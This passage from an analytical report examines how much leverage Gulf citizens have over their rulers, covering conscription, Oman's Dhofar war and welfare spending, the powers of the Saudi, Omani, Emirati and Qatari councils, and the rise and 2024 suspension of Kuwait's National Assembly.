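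The 1991 petition had also revealed that the rulers did not know who all their critics were. It circulated in schools and mosques before it reached the king, and the ruling family was shocked to find supposed supporters among the signatories. The state tapped telephones and censored mail, but fear of the security services also made people censor themselves, which may keep a government from learning how many critics it has.

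### Soldiers and protectors

Police and soldiers can refuse orders. Nosova reports that Kuwait's police chief, Jasim al-Qatami, resigned in 1956 after receiving an order to attack a demonstration. A foreign recruit is less likely to have relatives in the crowd, and he may lose his right to stay in the country if he disobeys. For decades most Gulf armies combined citizen officers with volunteers from countries such as Jordan, Pakistan and Yemen, according to the Middle East Institute. Bahrain used partly foreign security forces against its citizens in 2011.

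Three states have since introduced or restored compulsory service for male citizens. The terms below come from The National (2025) and the Carnegie Endowment.

| State | Start of conscription | Men liable | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Law passed in 2013 | Aged 18 to 35 | Originally 3 to 4 months; up to 12 since 2018 |
| UAE | 2014 | Aged 18 to 30 | 11 months with secondary education, 24 without |
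| Kuwait | 1961 to 2001, and again from 2017 | Aged 18 to 35 | 12 months |

Military need was part of the reason for conscription. The UAE lengthened compulsory service from 12 to 16 months in 2018, three years into its war in Yemen, according to Reuters' *UAE extends compulsory military service to 16 months* (2018). But governments also wanted to shape young citizens. CSIS's *Citizens in Training*, a study of the Emirati draft, concludes that the draft was meant to build the country as well as the army.

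Conscription could give citizens leverage if the army depends on them, because they could refuse to serve. But refusing is difficult. Kuwait can fine or jail men who fail to register, and men without a certificate of service can be barred from both public and private jobs (The New Arab's *Kuwait fixes loopholes in mandatory military service roll-out*). Some Gulf states also have few citizens to conscript. If citizens are still about 12 per cent of Qatar's residents, there are some 380,000 of them, and perhaps 3,000 or 4,000 Qatari men turn 18 each year. Even if all of these men served, Qatar could not raise a large army without foreigners.

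Since the war with Iran began, Gulf governments have looked for recruits beyond the men they already draft. In June 2026 Qatar let residents born in the country and children of Qatari mothers volunteer for national service (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Qatar Opens Military Enlistment to Residents Born in the Country*, 2026). Volunteers may receive allowances and a route to permanent residency (The National, *Qatar-born residents and children of Qatari mothers can now apply*, 2026). *Gulf states want women in uniform* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Gulf armies are also giving women more roles, with restrictions. Qatar's offer suggests that a ruler who needs more soldiers can recruit them by offering residence rights, without giving citizens more say in government.

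Foreign protection further reduces the need for citizen soldiers. Iraq quickly overran Kuwait's conscript army in 1990, and an international force drove the Iraqis out the following year. But protectors have their own interests. After Israel struck Doha in September 2025, Gulf governments sought closer ties with Turkey and Egypt, and Saudi Arabia strengthened its defence links with Pakistan, according to the Stimson Center's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security*. The 2026 war added to their doubts about American protection. If those doubts lead to larger citizen armies, rulers may depend more on the people who serve in them.

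### The Dhofar war and Oman's turn to welfare

In Oman, citizens took up arms against a ruler who had oil money but spent little of it on them. Sultan Said's 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He believed schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, reconstruct what happened next from British diplomatic records.

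A revolt began in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman, and by 1968 its Marxist leaders wanted to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. A second movement organised in the rest of Oman and attacked the armed forces there in 1970. That July, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father with British backing. Government spending more than doubled in 1971. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos told British officials that rapid development was important to the country's stability. He also kept spending heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976 with help from Iran.

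The revolt explains much of the timing of Oman's welfare state. Oil revenue had not produced one before 1970, and the records show that both Qaboos and the British saw development as a way to prevent revolution. But Said had faced the revolt for five years without changing course, so the change also required a coup and a foreign patron. Growing oil income then let Qaboos pay for both schools and soldiers. Other Gulf monarchies built welfare states without a guerrilla war, though Eibl and Hertog argue that their rulers also feared subversive movements. If they are right, there is no Gulf state without such a threat to compare with Oman.

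They therefore tested the idea on countries around the world. For each country where a strong movement threatened the regime, they used trends in countries that had faced no such movement to estimate how schooling and health would have developed without it. In oil-rich countries where the movement aimed to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated over the next 15 years. The results for primary school were mixed. Separatist movements had no comparable effect, and neither did threats in countries without much oil.

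Oman's turn to welfare during the rebellion supports the view that fear makes oil-rich rulers more generous. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head but made no such turn. In 2010, 109 of every thousand young children died there, against 9 in Oman. Qaboos gave Omanis much of what they had lacked, but he decided how to do it himself, and the rebels did not gain a share of power.

### What citizens can withhold

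| What rulers need | Can citizens withhold it? | A case in which they did |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Yes, but at great risk | Omanis revolted from 1965. A new sultan spent more on welfare, and the army defeated the rebels. |
| Soldiers and police | With difficulty, because states punish refusal and can recruit foreigners | Kuwait's police chief resigned in 1956 after an order to attack a demonstration. |
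| Support from the ruling family | Relatives can; other citizens have no part in it | The Saudi royal family deposed a king in 1964 and replaced him with his brother. |
| Support from merchants | Much less than before oil | Three traders left Kuwait in 1909, and the ruler cancelled new taxes. |
| Support from tribes | To some extent, though tribes also depend on state money and land | Residents of south-western Saudi Arabia held a sit-in over tribal land in 1995. |
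| Religious approval | Scholars can, but the ruler can replace them | Seven senior Saudi scholars refused to condemn a petition in 1992 and lost their posts. |
| Information about grievances | Yes, by keeping quiet | Saudi critics circulated a petition in 1991 before the king had seen it. |

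## What can the councils of Saudi Arabia, Oman, the UAE and Qatar do?

Each of these four states has a national council that debates laws and questions some officials, but the ruler can overrule it. Omani citizens elect one of their council's two chambers. In the UAE, the rulers of the seven emirates decide who may vote for half of the seats. In Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the ruler appoints every member. Three of the four states use the name shura council, a term for a consultative assembly that advises a ruler and may have limited powers over laws. Kuwait's elected parliament had far more power until the emir suspended it in 2024, and Bahrain has an elected lower house.

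A council that the ruler can overrule may still give citizens some influence, because ignoring its members in public is awkward. Political scientists who study dictatorships tend to stress how a council benefits the ruler. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argued in 2007 that autocrats set up legislatures when they need other people's cooperation. A ruler can get this cooperation through co-optation, giving a tribal leader or businessman a seat that brings status, contacts and a place to bargain quietly, all of which the member would lose by joining the opposition. The ruler can also learn from members' questions what people are complaining about.

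These accounts differ over what happens when the council and the ruler disagree, and over how much the public gets to know.

| State | Who chooses the members | Laws | Budget | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | The king | Reviews and proposes laws; the king decides | No vote | Cannot remove them |
| Oman | Citizens elect the Shura Council; the sultan appoints the State Council | Both chambers approve or amend bills; the sultan decides | Recommendations only | Shura Council can question some ministers, but not remove them |
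| UAE | Rulers appoint half; an electoral college elects half | Can amend or reject bills; the president and the rulers can override it | Comments only | Can question them, but not remove them |
| Qatar | The emir | Approves bills; two-thirds can override the emir's refusal, but he can suspend the law | Must approve it; needs the government's consent to amend it | Two-thirds can remove a minister |

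### Saudi Arabia

King Fahd created Saudi Arabia's present council in March 1992, ten months after religious scholars had petitioned him for a consultative assembly. His decree, which appears in the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Majlis Ash-Shura Law*, quotes the Quran's instruction to consult and cites an earlier council from the late 1920s. The king chooses the speaker and all 150 members from among scholars and specialists, and at least a fifth must be women, according to *Electoral system family*, a database from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy.

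The University of Bern's *Consultative Council Establishment Act* probably gives the original wording on disagreements between Saudi Arabia's council and cabinet. The council sent its decisions to the head of the cabinet. If the cabinet agreed, the decision went to the king for his consent. If it did not, the king could decide as he saw fit. King Fahd was also prime minister, so he settled disputes between the council and a cabinet he headed. Later decrees changed some articles, according to Saudipedia's *Shura Council Law in Saudi Arabia* (2024). Since 2003, disputed decisions have gone back to the council for reconsideration, but the king still makes the final decision.

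Saudi Arabia's council had little part in ending the ban on women driving, one of the country's best-known reforms of recent decades. In October 2013, three of its first female members asked it to recommend lifting the ban, but it declined to take up the proposal. King Salman ended the ban by decree four years later.

Saudis have voted only for municipal councils, which deal with roads, parks, rubbish collection and the like. Men elected half of the members in 2005 and 2011. In 2015 the elected share rose to two-thirds, and women voted and stood for the first time, winning about 20 of some 2,100 seats. About 1.5 million people had registered to vote, a small minority of adult Saudis. The councils' four-year term ran out at the end of 2019, and the government has not held elections since.

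### Oman

Oman's rulers widened the vote in stages. In 1991, notables in each district proposed three names for the Shura Council and the sultan picked one. Voters began to elect members directly in 2000, and all Omanis aged 21 or over have been able to vote since 2003, according to al Mukhaini's *Representative Councils in Oman* (2019). Parties are illegal, and candidates usually rely on their tribe for support.

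Oman's sultan appoints the second chamber, the State Council. He named 86 members after the October 2023 election, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sultan of Oman Appoints Members of State Council, including 18 Women*. The elected chamber, the Shura Council, has 90 members. If the chambers disagree about a bill, they vote on it together. When everyone is present, the appointed members need only three elected members to vote with them for a majority.

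Oman's elected chamber gained most of its powers after protests in 2011. Sultan Qaboos amended the Basic Statute, the country's constitution, so that members could approve or amend government bills, propose laws and question ministers. Al Mukhaini studied how they used these powers between 2011 and 2015. They asked more than 70 parliamentary questions, up from 15 in the previous four-year term. They also passed at least eight draft laws of their own, but the government neither acted on nor replied to any of them. It issued some laws while the chamber was in recess, so members could not scrutinize them. The government sent the draft budget in November, as barely intelligible lines of spending with a list of projects, and expected it back by mid-December.

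The members did win a dispute over consumer protection. The Council of Ministers had cut the powers of the Public Authority for Consumer Protection. After a public outcry, the Shura Council wrote to the sultan asking him to revoke or suspend the decision, and the government suspended it. Al Mukhaini thinks ministers gave way in such cases to defuse local protests. The letter gave the government a dignified way to back down, but it is unclear whether the letter would have worked without the outcry.

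In January 2021 Qaboos's successor, Haitham, issued a new Basic Statute and a separate law on the two chambers. Decree.om's *Royal Decree 7/2021 Issuing the Law of Majlis Oman* (2021) gives an English translation of that law. Al Talei (2021), in *Regressing Council Powers in Oman*, compares it with the earlier rules:

| Matter | After 2011 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with a minister | Five members could demand one | Five members propose it and a majority must agree |
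| Interpellation, the formal questioning of a minister | Fifteen members could force one | Fifteen members request it, the chamber's leaders check the request and a majority must agree |
| Laws that members propose | No deadline for the government to reply | The government must reply within a year and may refuse |
| Sessions on the budget | Members decided whether to meet in secret | Always secret |

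Omani law lets members interpellate, or formally question, only ministers who provide public services, and only for exceeding their powers in breach of the law. An interpellation cannot lead to a vote of no confidence, as it can in many parliaments. If two-thirds of the chamber agree on findings, its chairman presents them to the sultan.

Oman's government can now refuse the chamber's proposals, but it has to give reasons. Yaqoob al-Harthy, then the chamber's deputy chairman, told Al Talei that this new right to refuse was a "disaster". But the government had already been ignoring members' proposals, and now it at least has to explain itself. Al-Harthy also objected that several of the chamber's rights now rested on ordinary law instead of the constitution and could change overnight. This is a real loss, though the constitution had not protected those rights very well, since Sultan Qaboos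 had added them by decree and Sultan Haitham was able to replace the constitution the same way.

About 49 per cent of registered voters voted in 2019, which Al Talei attributes to a lack of faith in a weak chamber. No woman won a seat in the 2023 election, which was held after the chamber had lost powers. Officials reported a turnout of about 66 per cent, but Omanis could by then vote on their phones, so the rise may be due more to convenience than to trust.

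### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's Federal National Council has 40 members. The rulers' courts of the seven emirates appoint 20 of them, and since 2006 an electoral college has elected the other 20. Citizens can vote only if their emirate's ruler puts them on the college's list.

| Election | Members of the college | Votes cast | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6,595 | | |
| 2015 | 224,279 | 79,157 | 35% |
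| 2019 | 337,738 | 117,592 | 35% |
| 2023 | 398,879 | 175,487 | 44% |

The 2006 figures come from the UAE government's *The Federal National Council*, and the 2015 figures come from WordDisk's *Federal National Council* and ElectionGuide's *United Arab Emirates*. The size of the electoral college in 2019 comes from Khaleej Times' *UAE FNC elections 2023* (2023), and the remaining figures come from The National's *Early results of Federal National Council election announced* (2023). In 2006 the electoral college was so small that one member in fourteen stood as a candidate.

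The UAE's electoral college is now about sixty times as large as in 2006. If citizens are about a tenth of the country's residents, as older estimates suggest, there are roughly 1.1 million of them. If half to three-fifths of those are adults, the 2023 college included 59 to 71 per cent of adult citizens, and 26 to 31 per cent of adult citizens voted. Most adult Emiratis can therefore probably vote, but they can do so because a ruler has selected them, and the council has gained little power as the college has grown.

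Under the UAE's constitution, the cabinet sends federal bills to the Federal National Council, which may amend or reject them. If the president objects to its decision, he can send the bill back. If the council insists, he can still issue the law with the approval of the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates. Members of the Federal National Council may comment on the budget and question ministers, but the cabinet can stop a debate that it considers contrary to the country's highest interests.

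In March 2011, 133 Emiratis petitioned the president for elections open to all citizens and a council with full legislative powers. The authorities arrested five activists the following month. For the election that September, the rulers expanded the electoral college to about 129,000 people. Earlier that year they had set a new minimum of 300 electors for each seat, or 12,000 in all, with no maximum, according to the UAE government. They did not give the council full legislative powers.

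The rulers can also use their appointments to offset the voters' choices. In December 2018 the UAE's president called for women to make up half of the council (UAE Embassy's *Federal National Council*). Voters elected seven women in 2019, so the rulers had to appoint 13 more to reach 20. According to the UAE government, the elections are meant "to boost national loyalty" and public interest in national affairs.

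### Qatar

Qatar's emir appointed the whole Shura Council from 1972, when it had 20 members, until 2021, according to the council's *History*. A constitution that voters approved in 2003 promised elections for 30 of the council's 45 seats. The government renewed that promise four times before it held the elections on 2 October 2021. Turnout was 63.5 per cent, according to the Government Communications Office's *Shura Council*.

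Qatar's election law divided citizens by descent. Human Rights Watch's *Qatar election law exposes discriminatory citizenship* (2021) explains that Qataris whose families had settled in the country before 1930 could vote and stand for election. Naturalised citizens could not stand, and could vote only if they proved that a grandfather had been born in Qatar. Their children inherited the lower status. The law shut out many members of the Al Murra, one of the country's largest tribes.

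In August 2021 members of the tribe held four days of sit-ins near Doha. Relatives and supporters abroad said that the security forces had arrested at least 15 people. The government told Human Rights Watch that it had summoned only a small number of people, for hate speech and incitement. The protests subsided after tribe members reported that the emir had promised to consider their demands. A court later jailed four men from the tribe, two of them for life, on charges that included gathering crowds to demand changes to the law and threatening the emir (Middle East Eye).

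Tribes also shaped the result. *Qatar's Shura Council Elections*, by the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSIW), describes how Qatar's government assigned voters to districts by where their family or tribe had lived in the 1930s. Businessmen and former officials, including a former attorney general from the Al Murra tribe, won many of the seats. None of the 26 women who stood was elected. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, the emir was likely to use his 15 appointments to placate tribes that the districts had left without a seat.

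Three years later the emir, Sheikh Tamim, proposed ending the elections. He told the council on 15 October 2024 that contests among families and tribes could divide Qatari society. According to International IDEA's *Stability or Elections*, a council committee met the next day, and on 28 October all 45 members, including those elected in 2021, approved the constitutional amendments. A referendum followed on 5 November. The interior ministry reported a turnout of 84 per cent, with 90.6 per cent in favour (Al-Monitor's *Qatar votes overwhelmingly to scrap legislative polls* (2024)).

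International IDEA takes the result as a sign of trust in the leadership and a wish for stability. That may be right, but opponents had only three weeks to make their case, in a country that bans political parties and had jailed critics of the last election law. Some voters also stood to gain, because the amendments let naturalised citizens become ministers and council members, and many of these citizens had no vote in council elections to lose. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens’ right to political participation* (2024) rejects the referendum as unconstitutional.

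On paper, Qatar's council is the strongest of the four. Qatar's Government Communications Office's *Permanent Constitution of the State of Qatar* (2025), an English text that includes the 2024 amendments, sets out these powers:

- **Laws:** The emir can refuse to ratify a bill, but he must do so within three months and give reasons. If two-thirds of the members pass it again, he has to issue it. He may then suspend it for as long as he thinks necessary.
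- **Budget:** A new budget needs the council's approval. If the council withholds it, the old budget stays in force.
- **Ministers:** A third of the members can interpellate a minister, and two-thirds can then remove him.

In October 2025 Qatar's emir appointed all 49 members of the council. It takes 17 of them to formally question a minister and 33 to remove one. But the emir can dissolve the council and legislate with the cabinet until he appoints another, which he must do within six months. Like the current council, the elected one before it had no control over defence, security, economic or investment policy, as Mills and Barrington (2021) reported for Reuters.

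In the appointed council's first year, the committee on social affairs, labour and housing held 20 meetings and spent 12 of them on the role of parents in raising children. Another committee studied the social and ethical role of sports clubs. The council also amended and approved a draft law on drones on 14 April 2026, six weeks after the war with Iran began. The government replied with statements on two of the council's earlier proposals, one about how teachers can instil national identity. These details come from committee chairmen's accounts in Gulf Times' *Shura Council’s permanent committees play a key role in legislative body’s work* (2026). The council began its second annual session in October 2026 (Gulf Times, *Shura opens new session, elects committee heads*, 2026).

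### Do the councils give citizens influence?

Most of this evidence, especially Oman's secrecy rules, fits information and co-optation better than influence. The sultan can receive the findings of an interpellation, but no one may tell the public what members asked or what the minister answered. Voters would need to know both to hold ministers accountable. The secrecy lets the sultan learn about a minister's misconduct without giving the public a reason to turn against his government. Al Mukhaini argues that consultation has long helped the sultan "gauge and manage public discourse" without binding him to the outcome.

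He also describes how co-optation works. Tribal leaders take part in elections partly to look loyal, because a boycott would make them seem uncooperative. Once elected, members commonly receive land or government grants, although the constitution forbids them to profit from their office. Many members don't consider this corrupt, since they have no say over government contracts and little chance of keeping their seats.

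About two-thirds of the Shura Council's members change at each election. This is a problem for the theory, because a seat does not tie a notable to the state for long. The turnover may spread the benefits among more families. Voters may also be punishing members who achieve nothing, which al Mukhaini considers possible. But voting out a member does not remove the ministers, who make the decisions.

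Qatar's return to appointments is also hard to explain if rulers mainly want information. Elected members depend on voters, so they have more reason to pass on complaints than members who depend on the emir. Elections also show a ruler which people and causes have support. Sheikh Tamim gave up this source of information, perhaps because he valued peace among the tribes more or had other ways to learn what Qataris wanted. He said that the council was not a representative parliament and that its powers would be the same whether members were elected or appointed. If so, Qataris lost little power over policy, though they could no longer choose who would speak for them.

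Some influence may leave no public record. For example, a minister might drop an unpopular clause after a private conversation with a committee. Al Mukhaini found that Omani committees often made good recommendations on bills, and Qatar's council has amended several bills. It is much harder to find out whether citizens wanted those changes and whether the government had resisted them.

The clearest gains for Omanis came when many people were already angry. The consumer authority recovered its powers after a public outcry, and the Shura Council gained its powers after the 2011 demonstrations. In both cases, the government had reason to fear what citizens might do outside the council.

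## Why did Kuwait have a strong parliament, and how did it lose it?

Between 1963 and 2024, with two long breaks, Kuwait had an elected National Assembly that could force ministers from office. Qatar's council has a similar power only on paper, and the UAE's has none. Yet in *The Wages of Oil*, the political scientist Michael Herb (2015) calls all three countries "extreme rentiers", meaning that most working citizens hold public jobs at high wages that the government largely sets. Oil income alone therefore doesn't explain how much say citizens have. The three countries are about as close as the Gulf comes to a controlled comparison, although they differ in other ways. For example, only Kuwait borders Iraq.

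### How the Assembly could remove a minister

Voters elected 50 members of the Assembly. Ministers who had not won seats also sat and voted there, which helped the government pass laws. The cabinet could have up to 16 members, and if 15 of them were unelected and voted together, they needed only 18 elected members for a majority of the full house. But ministers could not vote on whether to remove a colleague, so the government had to win that vote among the elected members alone.

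The constitution, which appears in English in the Constitute Project's *Kuwait 1962 (reinst. 1992)* (1962), sets out the procedure:

1. Any member could file an interpellation against a minister on a matter within the minister's responsibilities.
2. The minister normally had at least eight days before the debate.
3. After the debate, ten members could demand a vote of confidence.
4. The Assembly had to wait at least seven days before voting.
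5. A minister who lost the support of a majority of members, not counting ministers, lost office at once.

One angry deputy was enough to start the process, whereas in Oman it takes a majority of the chamber.

In 1985 deputies used the procedure against the justice minister, Sheikh Salman al-Duaij, who came from a family closely related to the Al Sabah. They questioned him about money his young son had received from the compensation fund for the Souk al-Manakh crash. As was usual, he resigned before the Assembly could vote. *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (Herb, 2016) notes that the Assembly had never voted a minister out, but several had resigned because they expected to lose. The seven-day wait gave a minister time to count votes and leave with some dignity.

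The prime minister had more protection. If the Assembly declared that it could not cooperate with him, the emir could dismiss him or dissolve the Assembly. The prime minister was forced out after a dissolution only if the newly elected Assembly repeated the declaration.

The emir could issue urgent decrees while the Assembly was dissolved or between sessions, but they lapsed if he did not submit them to the Assembly afterwards or if it rejected them. A new emir had a year to name a crown prince, and a majority of the Assembly had to approve his choice. If it refused, he had to offer at least three candidates, and the Assembly picked one.

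The Assembly nearly had much less power over ministers. Four members of the merchant elite drafted the constitution with Sheikh Saad, a son of Emir Abdullah al-Salim. Saad tried to require a two-thirds vote to remove a minister instead of a majority, which would have meant 34 votes rather than 26 in a house of 50. One of the other drafters appealed to the emir, who sided against his son. In January 2006 the Assembly voted to remove Saad, who had become emir but was too ill to rule.

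### Why Kuwait and not its neighbours?

Crystal's explanation starts with Kuwait's merchants, who had bargained with the country's rulers before oil, while Qatar's merchants were too weak to do so. Herb tests this explanation by comparing more places, using steamship visits in the early 1900s as a rough measure of each port's trade, and so of its merchants' strength.

| Port | Steamship visits | Movement for a council in 1938 | Powerful parliament in 2016 |
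|---|---|---|---|
| Manama (Bahrain) | 65 | Yes, but Britain opposed it | No |
| Dubai | 50 | Yes, and it won a council for some months | No |
| Kuwait | 34 | Yes, and it won a council for some months | Yes |
| Doha (Qatar) | 0 | No | No |
| Abu Dhabi | 0 | No | No |

The role of merchants explains the fourth column of this table much less well than the third. The timing also fits poorly with Crystal's argument. After the ruler closed Kuwait's council in 1939, his relatives took most of the senior government posts, and the family ruled with few constraints for two decades. Herb adds that Sheikh Mubarak had already ruled as an autocrat in the early 1900s, but this seems too strong, since three traders forced Mubarak to cancel his taxes in 1909 by leaving.

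Herb's own explanation for Kuwait's strong parliament is the threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent on 19 June 1961, and within a week Iraq's prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it as Iraqi territory. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. In July the emir sent a delegation around the Arab capitals. When it met Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, the merchants in the group spoke, to show that the ruling family had support at home. After returning, the delegation advised that letting Kuwaitis take part in government would "take away a weapon that is often used against us". The emir began preparing elections in August. He had ruled since 1950 without any serious liberalisation, which suggests that the threat mattered more than his liberal views, but those views probably affected how much power the Assembly received.

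The merchants may deserve more credit than Herb gives them. They held four of the five seats on the drafting committee, which proposed the majority rule that Saad tried to change. The emir wanted a parliament in 1961 because of Iraq, but one with much weaker powers might have impressed Nasser just as well.

Splits in the ruling family explain less about the Assembly's creation. They mattered in 1938, when the ruler's relatives first backed the merchants' council and then helped close it, but Herb finds no comparable split behind the openings of 1962 and 1992. Later, however, rival princes hoped to become crown prince. Because the Assembly voted on the choice, deputies gained some influence over the family, and the emir had a reason to resent them.

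The 2026 war also tests Herb's argument, because Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies and Kuwait's rulers did not reopen parliament in response. Herb can answer that Iraq denied Kuwait was a real country, so Kuwait's rulers had to show that their people wanted them, whereas Iran's attacks raised no such question. He had also written that a foreign threat could lead to repression instead. That is plausible, but it means a threat alone does not predict what a ruler will do.

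### Did voters hold back the economy?

Kuwait's private sector has grown more slowly than the UAE's. Herb (2009), in *A Nation of Bureaucrats*, argues that the Assembly is part of the reason, because its deputies represent citizens on state salaries, who have little to gain from private business. Suppose a new port creates 10,000 private-sector jobs. At Kuwait's 2024 ratio, citizens would fill about 420 of them, and the port would pay little tax. A voter who works in a ministry would hardly notice the port, whereas a pay rise would reach her the following month. Her deputy therefore has reason to fight for public jobs, pay and subsidies, even if the money could have gone into roads or power stations that businesses need.

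Citizens of the UAE have little say in policy. Herb argues that policy there follows the interests of business owners, above all the ruling families, who profit from new hotels, ports and airlines whether or not citizens work in them. On this account, Dubai's economy differs from Kuwait's because Kuwaiti voters were able to get the economy they wanted.

The argument fits the incentives well, but it rests mainly on two countries, and the Assembly's design may explain part of the difference. Deputies could block the cabinet but could not form one, so they could take credit for a pay rise without answering for a failing economy. Herb himself describes the resulting paralysis. If deputies had been able to govern, the same voters might have supported different policies. Comparing growth before and after the Assembly's closure in 2024 could have helped separate these explanations, but the war has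 since cut Kuwait off from its export markets, which will make any such comparison hard to interpret.

Citizens also did not need a parliament to receive generous benefits. *The Wages of Oil* lists free health care, free education through university, marriage grants, cheap utilities and help with housing in all three extreme rentiers. Kuwaitis used the Assembly to defend such benefits, but Emiratis and Qataris received them without such an assembly.

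### The suspensions of 1976 and 1986

The Assembly lost some of its protection when Qasim fell in 1963 and Abdullah al-Salim died in 1965. The interior ministry rigged the 1967 election in at least one district. The ruling family closed the Assembly in 1976 and reopened it in 1981, hoping that new deputies would agree to reduce its powers, but they refused.

The opposition won a majority for the first time in 1985. It forced out the justice minister and began to formally question several other ministers, and the emir closed the Assembly again in 1986. MEES, an energy newsletter, attributes both closures to emirs' frustration with deputies who questioned ministers.

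Former deputies campaigned for the Assembly's return, most vigorously through gatherings in private homes in 1989 and 1990. The emir instead offered a National Council with few powers and held elections for it in spring 1990. Iraq invaded that August. In October the exiled ruling family met opposition leaders and other prominent Kuwaitis in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, where the opposition agreed to support the family if it restored the 1962 constitution. The United States, which led the force that freed Kuwait, also pressed for the Assembly's return. Kuwaitis elected a new Assembly in October 1992.

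### The suspension of 2024

The restored Assembly worked fairly steadily until the early 2000s, then fell into almost constant conflict with the government. Kuwait held ten elections in the 18 years from 2006, and only one Assembly completed its term, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. The disputes delayed a large refinery and a law that would have let the government borrow.

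Sheikh Mishal, a former security official, became emir in December 2023. He dissolved the Assembly in February 2024 over what he called offensive language by its members. Voters re-elected many of its members on 4 April. The prime minister declined to stay on, and his replacement could not form a government, according to Al-Monitor's *What next after Kuwait parliament's dissolution* (2024). On 10 May, four days before the new Assembly was due to meet, the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

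The emir justified dissolving the National Assembly by accusing some deputies of obstructing ministerial appointments and challenging his exclusive right to choose the prime minister and cabinet (Radio Pakistan's *Kuwaiti Emir dissolves National Assembly*). He also said that people he did not name had interfered in the choice of a crown prince, and that he would not let anyone exploit democracy "to destroy the state". He promised a review of how Kuwait's democracy worked.

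The emir suspended seven articles in whole or in part, according to a recording of the order on Dailymotion (2024). These articles required the Assembly's approval for every law, let it review decrees, gave it a role in amending the constitution, and required elections within two months of a dissolution. If the emir missed that deadline, the old Assembly would have returned automatically. The order also suspended Article 181, which forbids anyone to suspend the constitution except under martial law.

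The emir and the cabinet took over the Assembly's powers. In June 2024 the new crown prince, Sabah al-Khalid, took his oath before the cabinet without a vote by any elected body.

### What has happened since

The closure met little public resistance in the weeks that followed, and nothing like the mass demonstrations of 2011 and 2012. Some Kuwaitis were tired of the deadlock. Al-Monitor quoted the legal scholar Ibrahim al-Hammoud, who saw the closure as "a period of correction" but did not expect Kuwait to go without democracy for good. The Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* was similarly hopeful.

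But silence is poor evidence of consent when people can be jailed for speaking. In September 2026 Kuwait's highest appeal court issued final judgments against a large group of former deputies and activists, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Several of the cases concerned posts criticising compulsory fingerprinting and face scans, which the interior ministry had introduced in 2023. Musallam al-Barrak, who used to win more votes than any other Kuwaiti politician, received three years in prison for spreading false news, though he was abroad at the time. The court also convicted 15 people whom lower courts had acquitted, but did not sentence them. Three days later another court upheld an eight-year sentence against a former deputy, Mohammed al-Mutairi, partly for challenging the emir's powers.

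The emir has meanwhile legislated by decree. In March 2025 he issued the long-delayed debt law, which lets the government borrow up to 30 billion dinars (about 97 billion dollars). He also introduced the 15 per cent minimum tax on multinationals by decree. In August 2026 the cabinet approved drafts on the judiciary, economic courts and nationality (Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet Approves Major Judicial, Economic Court and Nationality Law Reforms* (2026)). The nationality changes took the right to vote and stand for election from naturalised citizens (Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026)) and widened the grounds for revoking citizenship (The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026)). The state has already revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024.

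The August law may be a sign that the emir plans to bring back an elected body of some sort, since a government has little reason to decide who may vote unless it expects some kind of election. The four years end in May 2028, but International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) points out that the order left no clear way to reconstitute the Assembly.

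### Rents and the survival of the Assembly

Kuwait had a powerful parliament for decades while oil paid for nearly everything, which is strong evidence that rents do not rule one out. The parliament's closure in 2024 did not follow a sudden rise in oil income, so rents do not explain its timing.

Oil revenues may explain why closing the Assembly caused Kuwait's ruler so little trouble. Charles I of England dissolved parliament in 1629 but had to summon another in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. When Sheikh Mishal dissolved Kuwait's parliament, his government still had its oil money. Rulers in countries that live on taxes have closed parliaments too, so relying on taxes makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

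Kuwaitis gained most when their rulers needed something from them. In 1961 and 1990, the ruling family had to show foreign governments that its people supported it, and at Jeddah in 1990 the opposition could have withheld that support. This gave Kuwaitis leverage that had nothing to do with their work or taxes. The leverage faded once the danger had passed, and the closures of parliament in 1976 and 1986 fit that pattern.

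The years after 2003 fit this explanation less well. American forces removed Saddam Hussein that year, yet the Assembly kept its powers for another two decades. Herb argues that it had built up its own supporters. Politicians owed their careers to elections, and many Kuwaitis were proud of having a parliament when their neighbours did not. Habit and pride seem able to protect an institution long after the original need has weakened, but they did not stop an emir who was willing to offend the Assembly's supporters. It is too early to say that Kuwaitis have no leverage left, since public pressure took several years to build after both earlier closures.

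## Do majlis audiences, diwaniyas and petitions make rulers answer?

Gulf citizens often get help by asking a ruler, an official or a well-connected neighbour in person, but they can rarely force a ruler to answer. They can attend a majlis, where a ruler or governor receives visitors and their requests. Kuwaitis also meet officials at diwaniyas, regular social gatherings in private homes. Groups of citizens have signed petitions for political reform, and governments now take complaints online. Kuwaitis have had few other channels since the emir closed their parliament in 2024.

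A ruler or official may grant a request because a rule obliges him to, because refusing would harm him, or because he chooses to. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if he refused. If a pension office denies a widow money she is legally entitled to, she can go to court. A deputy who turns away a voter may lose that person's vote, but a king who refuses someone a plot of land usually faces no consequences.

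### The ruler's majlis

At a typical audience, the petitioner waits his turn, greets the ruler or governor, briefly explains his problem and hands over a written petition. The ruler may decide on the spot. More often, an aide takes the petition and the ruler's office sends it to the department concerned. The petitioner then waits for a call or goes to the department to ask about it.

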